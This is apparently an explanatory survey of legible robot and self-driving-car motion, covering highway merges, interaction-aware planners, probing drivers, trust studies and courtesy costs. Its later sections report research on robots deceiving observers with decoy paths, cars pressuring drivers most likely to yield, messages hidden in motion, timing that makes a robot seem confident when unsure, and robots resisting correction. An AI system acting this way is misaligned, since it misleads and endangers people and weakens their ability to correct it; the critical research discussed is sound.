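When u is below d ÷ α, any leaning dies away and the robot keeps going straight. Above that threshold, even a tiny leaning caused by sensor noise grows until the robot turns. In the researchers' head-on trials, d was 0.5 and α was 0.1, so the threshold was 5. *Socially-Aware Opinion-Based Navigation with Oval Limit Cycles* (2024) uses the same threshold and converts the leaning into an oval detour. *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025) applies this kind of model to several robots that must pass through a corridor.

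Cathcart and colleagues ran 90 head-on trials with a wheeled robot and a walking participant. The robot was biased left, biased right or unbiased, and the participant was told to go straight, bear left or bear right. The unbiased robot always broke the deadlock, and when the participant walked straight at it, it went left about as often as right. Steering up to 45 degrees off course instead of 30 generally left more space between it and the participant but made the robot's path at least 4% longer on average.

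The participants already knew which way to walk, so these trials show that the robot commits to a side but not that people can tell which side it has chosen. Committing early can also mislead people. When the robot's bias conflicted with the participant's side, it first moved in the direction of its bias and then switched. A pedestrian without instructions might have trusted that first move and stepped into the robot's new path.

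## What happens on the road, when the observers are other drivers?

Two people who keep stepping the same way in a hallway can stop and try again, but a driver joining a highway has to merge before the lane ends. The driver coming up in the next lane has a few seconds to decide whether to make room.

### How a merge looks from the car behind

*A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour from input signals* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) describes a merge recorded on a real highway. The joining car was ahead, which suggested that it would go first, but it was much slower than the other car, so it might not. The joining driver accelerated and the other driver slowed down, which settled the order. The joining driver then kept accelerating to hold the gap open, and the other stopped slowing down.

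Sideways drift is a third cue, but it may come late. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings of real merges in *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic*. They say that the driver behind usually has only a vague idea of the merging car's intent until its front wheel crosses the line. By the time the car's centre reaches the line, the driver behind can no longer pass it without a collision. They use these two moments to define the part of the merge they study, but don't test what drivers believed before the wheel crossed.

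Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide moves between lanes 3.5 metres wide at a steady rate over six seconds. Its wheel crosses the line after about 1.5 seconds, and its centre reaches the line 1.5 seconds later. If the car gave no earlier sign, the driver behind has only the time between those two moments to respond while the car's intent is clear and which car goes first is still undecided. Drifting towards the line beforehand, as in the invented merge with plans A and B, gives the driver more time.

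The merging driver also has to read the driver behind. Wang and colleagues sorted the merges into courteous ones, in which the other driver gave way, and rude ones, in which the other driver competed for the space. Merging drivers relied on different information at different moments, and which information was useful also depended on whether the other driver was courteous or rude.

A planner that treats other drivers as moving obstacles can be both too cautious and too abrupt. In dense traffic, there may be no safe gap until another driver makes one, and a car that waits in the middle of its lane gives nobody a reason to let it in. When a gap does appear, the planner may take it at once, so the driver behind sees a car that had seemed likely to stay in its lane suddenly move across.

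### Planning through the other driver's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, replaced the moving obstacle with a driver who reacts. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives the method in full. The first step is to learn what drivers want. The driver's reward at each moment is a weighted sum of features:

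r_H = w · φ(x, u_R, u_H)

Here x is the positions, headings and speeds of the cars, u_R is what the robot car does, u_H is what the human driver does, and φ is a list of features such as speed, distance from the lane's centre and closeness to other cars. The weights w say how much each feature matters. People drove in a simulator, and inverse reinforcement learning found the weights that made their driving most probable under the exponential rule:

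P(u_H | x, u_R, w) ∝ exp(R_H(x, u_R, u_H))

R_H is the driver's total reward over a short planning horizon. The method is easier to use for a car than for a many-jointed arm, because the only controls to plan are steering and acceleration.

The robot car then plans around a driver who reacts and already knows its plan. The driver's best response is u_H*, and the car's best plan given that response is u_R*:

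u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

Sadigh assumes that the human driver knows the car's plan, arguing that the planning horizon is short enough for a person to work out what the car is about to do.

To improve its plan step by step, the car needs to know how its reward changes when the plan changes slightly. Part of the change is direct, and part comes through the driver:

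dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + ∂R_R/∂u_H × ∂u_H*/∂u_R

The last factor is the difficult one, because there is no formula for the driver's best response. But at the best response, the slope of the driver's reward is zero, and it has to stay zero as the car's plan shifts. Differentiating that condition gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

As an invented example, let a be how far the car drifts towards the driver's lane and h how hard the driver brakes, in suitable units. Suppose the driver dislikes both braking and braking too little for the drift, so that R_H = −h² − (a − h)². The driver's best response is h = a/2, and the formula gives the same slope, −(−4)⁻¹ × 2 = 1/2. The car can therefore predict half a unit of extra braking for every extra unit of drift. It repeats this calculation at every step, using model predictive control (MPC).

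In simulation, an autonomous car that treated a human driver as an obstacle merged behind the driver, while one that allowed for the driver's response merged ahead. Sadigh and colleagues describe the second car as anticipating that the driver would brake. To get a driver to change lanes, the car blocked two lanes and left a third free. At a junction, it backed up slightly, and the other driver went first.

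The planner contains no signals and no variable for what the driver believes, even though backing up looks like a polite "after you". Reversing presumably works in the model because it leaves more space, which makes going ahead more attractive to the driver. A person might notice the space and also take the reversing as a message, so motion chosen only for its physical effect can still be easy to read, though nothing in the calculation ensures this.

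Ten licensed drivers tested the planner in a simple two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's reward covered only its speed and avoiding collisions. In the other conditions, Sadigh added a term for a particular effect on the person:

| Added to the car's reward | What the car did | What the drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| The driver goes slower | Merged in front | Drove more slowly than in the control condition |
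| The driver moves left, or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved further to the side the reward favoured |
| The driver crosses the junction first | Backed up slightly | Went first significantly more often |

All three effects were statistically clear, although the drivers didn't match the model's predictions exactly. The experiment is good evidence that such a planner can influence people, but weak evidence about legibility. The researchers measured what drivers did, not what they thought the car was doing, and a driver will brake for a car that cuts in whether or not she expected it to.

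The first reward was designed to make the drivers slow down, so the fact that they did doesn't show that traffic flowed better. In the 2018 extension, Sadigh and colleagues report that the car is more efficient when it models the other driver as someone who reacts than when it models them as a moving obstacle.

Sadigh names a short horizon and the restriction to one human driver as limitations. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) addresses the short horizon by adding a longer-term plan on top of the short-term one. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the short-horizon car sped up, then braked and stayed behind. In a merge that started with the robot behind the human, cars with the longer-term plan overtook and merged in front. To another driver, speeding up and then braking could well look like a change of mind. A longer horizon may therefore also make a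 car easier to read, though the simulations didn't test this.

### Nudging in to find out who is driving

The planner so far uses one set of weights for everybody, but some drivers will brake for a merging car and others won't. In Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, the car treats the driver's type as unknown and moves in ways that will reveal it. The car is now the observer, and it updates its belief b about the type φ by Bayes' rule (φ no longer stands for the list of features). Its reward combines progress with how much it expects to learn:

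r_R = H(old b) − H(new b) + λ × r_goal

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when every type is equally likely. Here λ sets the weight of the ordinary driving goal.

Suppose that, according to the car's model, the driver beside it is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If the car stays in its lane, both kinds of driver keep going, so it gets no information about which kind this one is. If it nudges towards the driver's lane, an attentive driver might brake nine times in ten and a distracted one twice in ten. Braking would raise the probability that the driver is attentive to 82%, and no reaction would lower it to 11%. On average, the nudge removes about 40% of the car's initial uncertainty.

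The planner produced three such manoeuvres: nudging into the next lane, braking in front of a car behind, and inching into a junction. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove against it in a simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Over all the trials, including those with a car that only watched, the average estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car identified both kinds of driver more accurately than the watching car. When the driver turned out to be distracted, the probing car moved back into its own lane, braked less, or backed away from the junction.

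The researchers created the distracted type by lowering an ordinary driver's weights for avoiding collisions, rather than by learning from distracted people. They also assumed that a driver's type stays fixed, though they acknowledged that a defensive driver might become aggressive when probed. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) also assumes a fixed type and again finds advantages over passive learning, but only in simulation.

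Probing can make a car harder to read, because the same nudge may mean that the car is about to merge or that it is testing whether the other driver is paying attention. Braking on an open road is worse, since the driver behind can see the brake lights but no reason for them. By the principle of rational action, the driver will look for an obstacle that isn't there. Sadigh and colleagues didn't test how people feel about being probed.

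### When both drivers are still deciding

In the planner's model, the robot car leads and the human responds, whereas in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) both drivers influence each other throughout. The framework also drops the common game-theory assumptions that drivers calculate the best possible action and that they don't communicate.

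Each driver has a plan, which in the example implementation minimises

cost = sum over the next 4 seconds of (speed − desired speed)² + (acceleration input)²

Each driver also has a belief about where the other car will be at each of sixteen moments over those four seconds. Each belief is a bell curve, centred at first on the position the car would reach at its present speed, and its width depends on how hard the car could brake or accelerate. If the maximum braking and acceleration are 2.5 metres per second squared, ignoring drag, the standard deviation is about 0.4 metres one second ahead and 6.7 metres four seconds ahead. The driver revises these beliefs as the other car moves.

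In the merging model, perceived risk is the probability that the driver's planned positions will overlap with those the driver expects the other car to take. The driver sticks to the plan until this risk rises above a personal threshold, then changes it just enough to bring the risk back down. Once the risk has stayed below a second, lower threshold for a while, the driver returns to normal driving. A driver with a high threshold leaves the other driver to avoid the collision and looks aggressive, although nothing in the model rewards winning.

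This belief is simpler than the one behind legible motion because it concerns where the car will be, with no hidden goal to infer. Steady motion still helps, since inconsistent behaviour widens the other driver's bell curves. The drivers communicate only by carrying out their plans, so they never exaggerate. But Siebinga and colleagues note that a designer could add signals, such as slowing down purely to let someone go first.

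They compared the merging model with nine pairs of people. Each pair sat behind a curtain with headphones on and drove two cars towards a point where their roads joined. The drivers could accelerate or brake but not steer, and neither had right of way. They had to keep their initial speed of around 10 metres per second yet avoid a collision. In every trial, the cars would have collided if neither driver had acted.

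| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 990 trials | 28 | 29 |
| Average gap at the merge point | 4.5 metres | 4.8 metres |
| Driver due to arrive further ahead | More likely to go first | More likely to go first |
| Driver who started faster | Less likely to go first | Less likely, but a weaker effect |
| One driver stopping completely | Never | Occasionally |

The geometry of the merge explains the odd-looking result in the fourth row. If two cars are due to reach the merge point together, the slower one must be closer to it for most of the approach. The slower car usually went first, so people seem to have given more weight to which car was ahead than to which was faster.

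The model also reproduced an imbalance within some pairs, in which one driver made nearly all the speed changes. It was worse at predicting which pairs and situations would produce large or small gaps. The researchers had chosen the two risk thresholds for each of the 18 drivers to match these same trials, and set ten other values by hand. The result therefore shows that the model can describe these drivers, but does not show that it can predict how new ones would behave.

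The complete stops began with a misunderstanding. In one case, a simulated driver accelerated, so the other braked. The first driver then switched to braking too, and eventually had to stop to avoid a collision. Some of the human drivers also changed their minds, and those trials ended either in a collision or in a smaller change of speed. A planner that recalculates many times a second could easily cause the same confusion if it kept switching between going first and giving way.

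### What makes a driver trust a merging car?

In *Would You Trust a Vehicle Merging into Your Lane?*, Goto and Eder (2023) put 25 licensed drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. Each drove in a slow queue, ten metres behind the car in front, while an automated car in a closing lane tried to merge into that gap. The automated car matched the queue's speed, switched on its indicator and waited for the participant to make room. If the participant refused, it merged behind them.

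The automated car started level with a point near the participant, in the middle of the gap, or near the leading car. When it started near the leading car, it had to drop back to leave enough room behind that car. It dropped back gently or sharply, starting one or three seconds after the indicator came on. Every version ran with two merging lane lengths, 100 and 200 metres.

Goto and Eder expected drivers to find the car's intent clearer and trust it more when it was near the leading car, because drivers look ahead more easily than to the side. Position made no significant difference to either rating, but drivers refused to give way significantly more often when the car was close to them than when it was near the leading car. This might be because drivers have to fall back further to make room for a car beside them. The indicator was on in every version, so drivers probably knew the car's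 intent wherever it was.

Braking affected trust more clearly. Drivers rated the car as more cooperative and trustworthy when it slowed at 0.5 metres per second squared than when it slowed at 2.0. When the braking was gentle, they trusted the car less if it waited three seconds before slowing than if it waited one. They most trusted the version that was near the leading car and began to slow gently after one second.

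Goto and Eder had expected drivers to forgive harsher braking near the end of the lane, but they found no sign of this. Drivers trusted both gentle versions less in the shorter lane, apparently because those versions took longer to get ready to merge. Goto and Eder therefore recommend that a car running out of lane take the middle of the gap, where it doesn't need to drop back, and merge as soon as there is room.

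Across all the ratings, trust correlated more strongly with how cooperative and reasonable the car seemed than with how clear its intent was. Similarly, people in the hallway preferred the robot that adapted to them over one that committed to a side just as early. But clarity varied little here, so the experiment can't show how much less drivers would trust a car whose intent was completely unclear.

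### Indicators, displays and messages

An indicator is an obvious alternative to legible motion. It adds no time to the manoeuvre, needs no model of what counts as efficient, and has a meaning that drivers already know. But the same flashing light can mean that a car is about to move or that it is waiting to be let in, and it doesn't show whether the car will pull in ahead of you or behind you. Other drivers have to judge that from the car's position and speed.

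Bayes' rule shows how the two kinds of evidence combine, if the light and the motion are treated as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver sees a 10% chance of the next car moving over in the next few seconds. If cars about to move over are nine times as likely as others to be indicating, the light raises this to 50%. If the car also edges towards the line, which is four times as common among cars about to move over, the probability rises to 80%. If it hangs back instead, which is only a quarter as common among such cars, the probability falls to 20%. A planner that switches on the indicator but then moves the car as if it were staying in its lane can therefore undo most of the signal's benefit.

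Cars can avoid the guesswork by telling each other what they will do. In *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Mahajan and Zhang (2023) simulated a highway car that told a merging car whether it would keep going, change lanes, speed up or slow down. The merging car learned by trial and error in five training runs. With the messages, every run produced a policy that didn't crash, while without them one run in five still crashed when the other car kept its speed, and up to two in five when it slowed down. When told that the other car would slow down, the merging car went ahead of it at full speed, but without the message it slowed down too and merged behind.

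These messages worked partly because the sender always did what it had announced, and because the receiver was a program that could use the information directly. A human driver would need a display, which an older car might not have. The simulation also doesn't compare messages with legible motion, because the sending car moved the same way in both conditions.

External displays can reach people who have no equipment. Mahajan and Zhang describe earlier field experiments and simulations in which showing a vehicle's intent to pedestrians improved their behaviour. A display may suit someone standing at a crossing better than a driver in a moving queue, who has little time to look at it. Even if a car displays its intent to merge, it still forces somebody to brake if it leaves no room.

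### Driverless cars in ordinary traffic

In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), riders complained that driverless taxis lacked the informal signals human drivers use, such as flashing the headlights in thanks, honking briefly after a merge, or honking as a warning on a blind bend. One pointed out that human drivers get ready to move when they see another car's brake lights go off. Another said that if a robotaxi hesitates, someone may cut in and keep it from moving at all, and one avoided the service in heavy traffic for fear of getting stuck.

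This is consistent with a car that waits because it can't find a gap and can't signal to other drivers that it needs one. But passengers see the other drivers only from inside the robotaxi, so they can report that somebody cut in, but not whether that driver misread the hesitation, took it as an invitation, or understood it and took advantage.

*Walking with Robots* (2026) describes an analysis by Brown and colleagues of social media clips showing self-driving cars in real traffic. They identified what they call "the halting problem", a name borrowed from computer science for trouble with machines that stop in traffic, which researchers have also found in other robots. *Walking with Robots* also notes a recurring finding that people do extra work around robots in public, clearing space and adapting to how the robots move. Clips posted on social media probably overrepresent strange encounters,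 so they can show kinds of misunderstanding but not how common each one is.

Crash statistics don't measure how well other drivers understand a driverless car. The car could have few crashes because other drivers understand it, because it stops whenever it is unsure, or because people have learned to keep their distance. Many crashes also have nothing to do with anyone's intent. Wang and colleagues cite an official estimate of nearly 30,000 merging collisions a year in the United States, but the total doesn't show how many happened because one driver misread another. In Siebinga and colleagues' simulator, people and the model had almost the same number of collisions, but only the model's misunderstandings brought a car to a complete stop.

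To measure legibility on the road, researchers would need to know what the driver behind did and when. If drivers begin to slow for a driverless car before its wheel crosses the line, they have probably recognised that it is about to change lanes, and researchers could compare this with how early they slow for a human driver in the same situation. Public recordings may not capture enough of the variability in real driving for this. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared a widely used set of 20-second clips, released by the driverless-car company Waymo, with separate recordings of driverless cars in Phoenix, Arizona. They looked at cars setting off from traffic lights, following one another and changing lanes. They concluded that models built only on the Waymo clips may understate how variable and risky real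 driving is. That variability includes sudden stops and late lane changes that surprise other drivers, so a study that relied on the clips alone could make driverless cars look easier to read than they are.

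## Can a robot that models its observers also mislead or pressure them?

A late lane change may surprise another driver because she misread the car's earlier motion or because that motion was misleading. A planner can use the observer model behind legible motion to raise or lower the probability that an observer assigns to the robot's true goal.

In the two-cup scene, a hand reaching for the right-hand cup could take any of these paths. The cost is again twice the path length.

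| Path | Belief in the right-hand cup, one unit forward | Extra length |
|---|---|---|
| Bent right, through (1, 1) | 77% | 7% |
| Straight to the cup | 58% | None |
| Up the middle to (0, 3), then across | 50% | 7% |
| Bent left, through (−1, 1) | 23% | 22% |

Hiding the goal takes no more effort here than showing it. Misleading the observer takes a detour about three times as long, because the hand has to come back from the wrong side.

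### What people make of deceptive motion

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, studied how people deceive through movement and developed a mathematical model that lets a robot do the same. When they asked six people to draw deceptive paths for a dot, about two thirds of the drawings used a decoy, in which the dot seems to head for the wrong goal and turns late. Others switched back and forth between goals or kept to the middle. The planner can produce all three kinds of path by changing which belief it aims to create in the observer. A longer version, *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), adds experiments on repeated deception.

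The decoy was the most deceptive of these paths to the 313 people who watched them online, as the model had predicted. The path up the middle also misled more people than expected. Many viewers were sure the dot was "clearly" going for one of the goals when it was moving straight between them.

Decoys also worked with HERB's arm. Viewers relied on the principle of rational action, and one wrote that the first movement would have been inefficient if the robot were reaching for the other bottle. When the arm finally turned, some dismissed the turn as an adjustment of its angle.

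Twelve people then played a game in which they had to guess which bottle HERB would take and grab it first. After two rounds of ordinary motion, the robot used a decoy. Seven players thought it had deceived them on purpose, two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way. Players rated the robot as a better opponent afterwards but trusted it less. One player's trust didn't fall, because the robot had broken no rules. Twelve people are too few to show how common each reaction is, but their answers suggest that a robot could mislead people who then attribute its movement to mechanics.

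Decoys become less effective with repetition, since a player who expects one can pick the other goal. In a six-round online test with 51 people, the decoy fooled everyone in the first round but far fewer people in the last. A robot that mixed decoys with legible motion fooled people more often overall than one that always used decoys or always stayed ambiguous, because the legible motion kept people believing the decoys.

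Dragan and colleagues see uses for deception in games, sport and physical therapy, where a robot might trick patients into exerting more force. They also point out that a robot that can plan deception can measure how misleading its ordinary motion is, and so avoid deceiving people by accident.

### Clear to some people and unreadable to others

Yammanuru and colleagues define illegibility as one minus legibility, and their planner gives each observer a weight. If two observers have equal and opposite weights and see exactly the same stretch of a path, any gain from informing one is cancelled by the loss from informing the other. The robot can treat them differently only by using parts of the path that one of them can't see.

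In one simulated layout, the two observers' fields of view overlapped only partly, and a straight path gave both a legibility score of 0.438. The planner found a route through the first observer's field of view that avoided the second's entirely, which raised the first score to 0.540 and cut the second to zero. When one field of view lay wholly inside the other, the score of the observer the robot was supposed to inform also fell, from 0.431 to 0.390, even though the planner gave the unwelcome observer only a quarter as much weight. The observers were again simulated with formulas.

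A secret key offers a way round the problem of shared views. Chang, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel*, hide messages in the small random variations of a robot's movement. Only someone with the key can recover the message, by comparing the recorded motion with patterns the key generates. Four real robots together sent an eight-bit message in ten seconds. A regulator might use this to read a robot's operator number from ordinary video. The message needn't relate to the robot's goal, so it doesn't help bystanders anticipate where the robot will go.

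### Informing a person or pressuring one

A robot can also influence what a person does by changing the consequences of her choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver assigns a penalty of 2 to braking and 0 to keeping her speed while the lane ahead is clear. If a robot car pulls across in front of her, keeping her speed risks a crash, and the penalty for it rises to 100. She brakes, whatever she believed about the car's intent beforehand.

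The difference between the two kinds of influence is clear when the driver already knows what the car will do. A signal then gives her no new information, but a car in her path influences her as much as before. The interaction-aware driving planner assumes that drivers know its plan, so the influence it calculates comes from the car's position, not from information.

Many movements do both. In the earlier merge example, drifting towards the gap raised from 0.5 to 0.9 the chance that the driver made room. She might have made room because she understood what the car was trying to do and didn't mind, or because she was afraid it would hit her. The planner calculates the same expected cost in either case.

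There is a good case for some assertiveness. A car that never makes anyone brake can get stuck at a merge or a four-way stop and hold up everyone behind it. Human drivers often pull in front of people who can slow down. If one driver brakes briefly, several others may well save more time than she loses.

But the car's passengers get most of the benefit, while the driver who brakes never agreed to the exchange. She also shares the danger if the car wrongly predicts that she will brake. And a planner that can tell drivers apart has a reason to impose on whoever is most likely to give way. In the simulations in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a merging car sped up to test the drivers on the main road, then merged ahead of a conservative driver further back instead of the aggressive one in front. When all the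 drivers were aggressive, it kept slowing down until it could merge. The paper argues that this fits what human drivers expect. Merging ahead of someone who keeps a longer gap may also require less braking. Still, if many cars drove like this, considerate drivers would do most of the yielding.

### Counting the other driver's inconvenience

Better models of people can make this problem worse. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observe that as planners improve, cars go from too conservative to too aggressive, because they become better at pursuing a selfish objective. They therefore add a courtesy term:

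total cost = car's own cost + w × max(0, driver's cost under the plan − driver's cost in the alternative)

The alternative is what the driver could have achieved in some fairer situation, and w is the weight on courtesy. Suppose cutting in has a cost of 10 for the car and 6 for the driver, while merging behind has costs of 12 and 2. The driver's cost in the alternative is also 2. The totals are then 10 + 4w for cutting in and 12 for merging behind, so the car merges behind once w exceeds 0.5. Leaving the driver better off than in the alternative does not lower the car's total. Sun and colleagues justify this with the finding that people mind losses more than they value equal gains.

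In simulation, a higher weight made the car leave a larger gap when it merged in front of someone, so the person braked less or not at all. When the person was driving slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind instead. It also waited for an oncoming driver to pass before turning left, whereas the selfish car turned at once and forced the driver to brake.

Whether a robot car yields depends on the alternative used to measure how much it inconveniences a person. In one scene, a person wants to turn right as the car approaches from the left. If the alternative is a world without the car, or one in which the car does all it can to help, making the person wait counts as an inconvenience, so the car yields. If the alternative is that the car continues at its present speed, the person would have had to slow down anyway, so the car goes first with no penalty. Choosing the alternative amounts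 to deciding who has priority, which optimisation can't settle.

A car that is courteous to one driver can also put pressure on another. On a partly blocked road, a car with a high courtesy weight backed up to stop a third car from getting in the way of the driver it was being courteous to, because its objective included only that driver's inconvenience. Sun and colleagues list how to be courteous to several people at once and how to set the weight as unsolved problems.

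Human drivers also seem to consider the inconvenience they cause others. Sun and colleagues learned cost functions from 100 real lane changes on a Californian highway and tested them on another 53. With the courtesy term, the predicted paths were closer to what the drivers had done and left more room for the driver behind. Some drivers may have left room only to avoid being hit from behind, so courtesy may not be the whole explanation.

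*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) measures courtesy by how much the car changes the other driver's likely behaviour from what it would be if the car weren't there. This measure would penalise even a change that helped the driver, whereas the 2018 term ignores such changes. Neither measure includes what the driver believes, so a courteous car that hangs back to merge behind someone could still look undecided.

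### Showing what a robot values

A driver who knows that a self-driving car is trying to merge may still not know whether it will cut in or wait. That depends on how the car's objective weighs efficiency against safety. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) used a simulated car to teach people this trade-off by example. The program modelled how a person would update beliefs about the car's objective, then picked the traffic situations where the car's behaviour would reveal most about it. An empty road reveals little, because cautious and aggressive cars drive much the same on it.

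People watched the chosen examples, then had to pick out the car's path in new situations. A program that assumed people reason perfectly needed to show only one example, since in principle that ruled out every other objective. People learned more from a program that assumed they would reject an objective only if it led to a visibly different path, but this program didn't clearly beat a random set of examples.

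The reason seems to be that people overgeneralise. Those who saw the car merge in front but never behind tended to think it always merged in front, and they predicted its behaviour worse than people who had seen neither. When Huang and colleagues made sure the chosen examples included every type of manoeuvre, those examples worked better than random ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

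Genuine behaviour can also mislead. For example, a manufacturer could show customers only a car's gentle merges. People can also draw different conclusions from the same clip. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) points out that one viewer of a merging car might infer that it is aggressive, and another that it just likes changing lanes.

A robot's timing can affect how confident it seems. Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018), in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, showed 40 people a robot arm carrying a cup along the same path with different timings. A pause made the robot seem less confident and less competent. Moving faster made it seem more confident but not significantly more competent, and made the cup seem lighter.

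Zhou and colleagues' model of confidence assumes that a robot learns about its surroundings as it moves, and learns more when it moves slowly. An unsure robot therefore has more reason to move slowly. Suppose uncertainty is 1 divided by precision, and a slower reach adds one unit of precision. For a robot that starts with a precision of 0.5, uncertainty falls from 2 to 0.67. For one that starts with a precision of 1, it falls only from 1 to 0.5. An observer who reasons this way will take slowness as a sign of doubt. The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's ratings, although the researchers chose its settings to fit those same ratings.

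A robot could use this model to slow down or pause when it is unsure, which would give people a reason to step in. The same calculation can also find the timing that makes a robot look confident when it isn't, because the formula doesn't require the state the robot conveys to match its actual state.

Researchers have largely not tested whether such signals help people correct a robot. Huang and colleagues measured people's predictions, and Zhou and colleagues measured their impressions. The earlier study of people correcting a robot arm found no clear benefit from legible paths. Understanding a robot's objective also helps little if the robot resists correction. Dragan reports that a robot has a provable incentive to accept human oversight if it is uncertain about its objective and treats people's orders as evidence of what they want. Legible motion doesn't create this incentive, which comes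 from how the robot treats its objective.

### Is a legible robot an honest one?

Legibility resembles honesty because the score rewards true beliefs about the robot's intent, but it covers only the intent that the designer chose to reveal. A car can make it clear that it is about to force its way in, and this may even help it, since a driver who sees the threat early has more time to give way. Legibility leaves that driver better informed and probably safer, but it doesn't improve the car's objective.

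The score also treats the true goal as fixed. Suppose a car drifts towards the next lane, the driver behind brakes to make room, and the car then stays where it is because traffic in its own lane has sped up. If its planner sets a new goal each time it replans, every plan can score well for legibility, since the car was planning to merge when it drifted. But the driver braked for nothing, and she can't tell whether the car changed its goal or drifted only to make her fall back. The game with HERB suggests that people would disagree about which it was.

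To be honest over time, a robot must therefore commit to some extent to signals that people have already acted on. A designer could add a penalty for changing intent after someone has yielded, much as Sun and colleagues penalise inconvenience. The penalty would have to allow exceptions, because a car that has signalled a merge must still be able to abandon it if a motorcycle appears in the gap.
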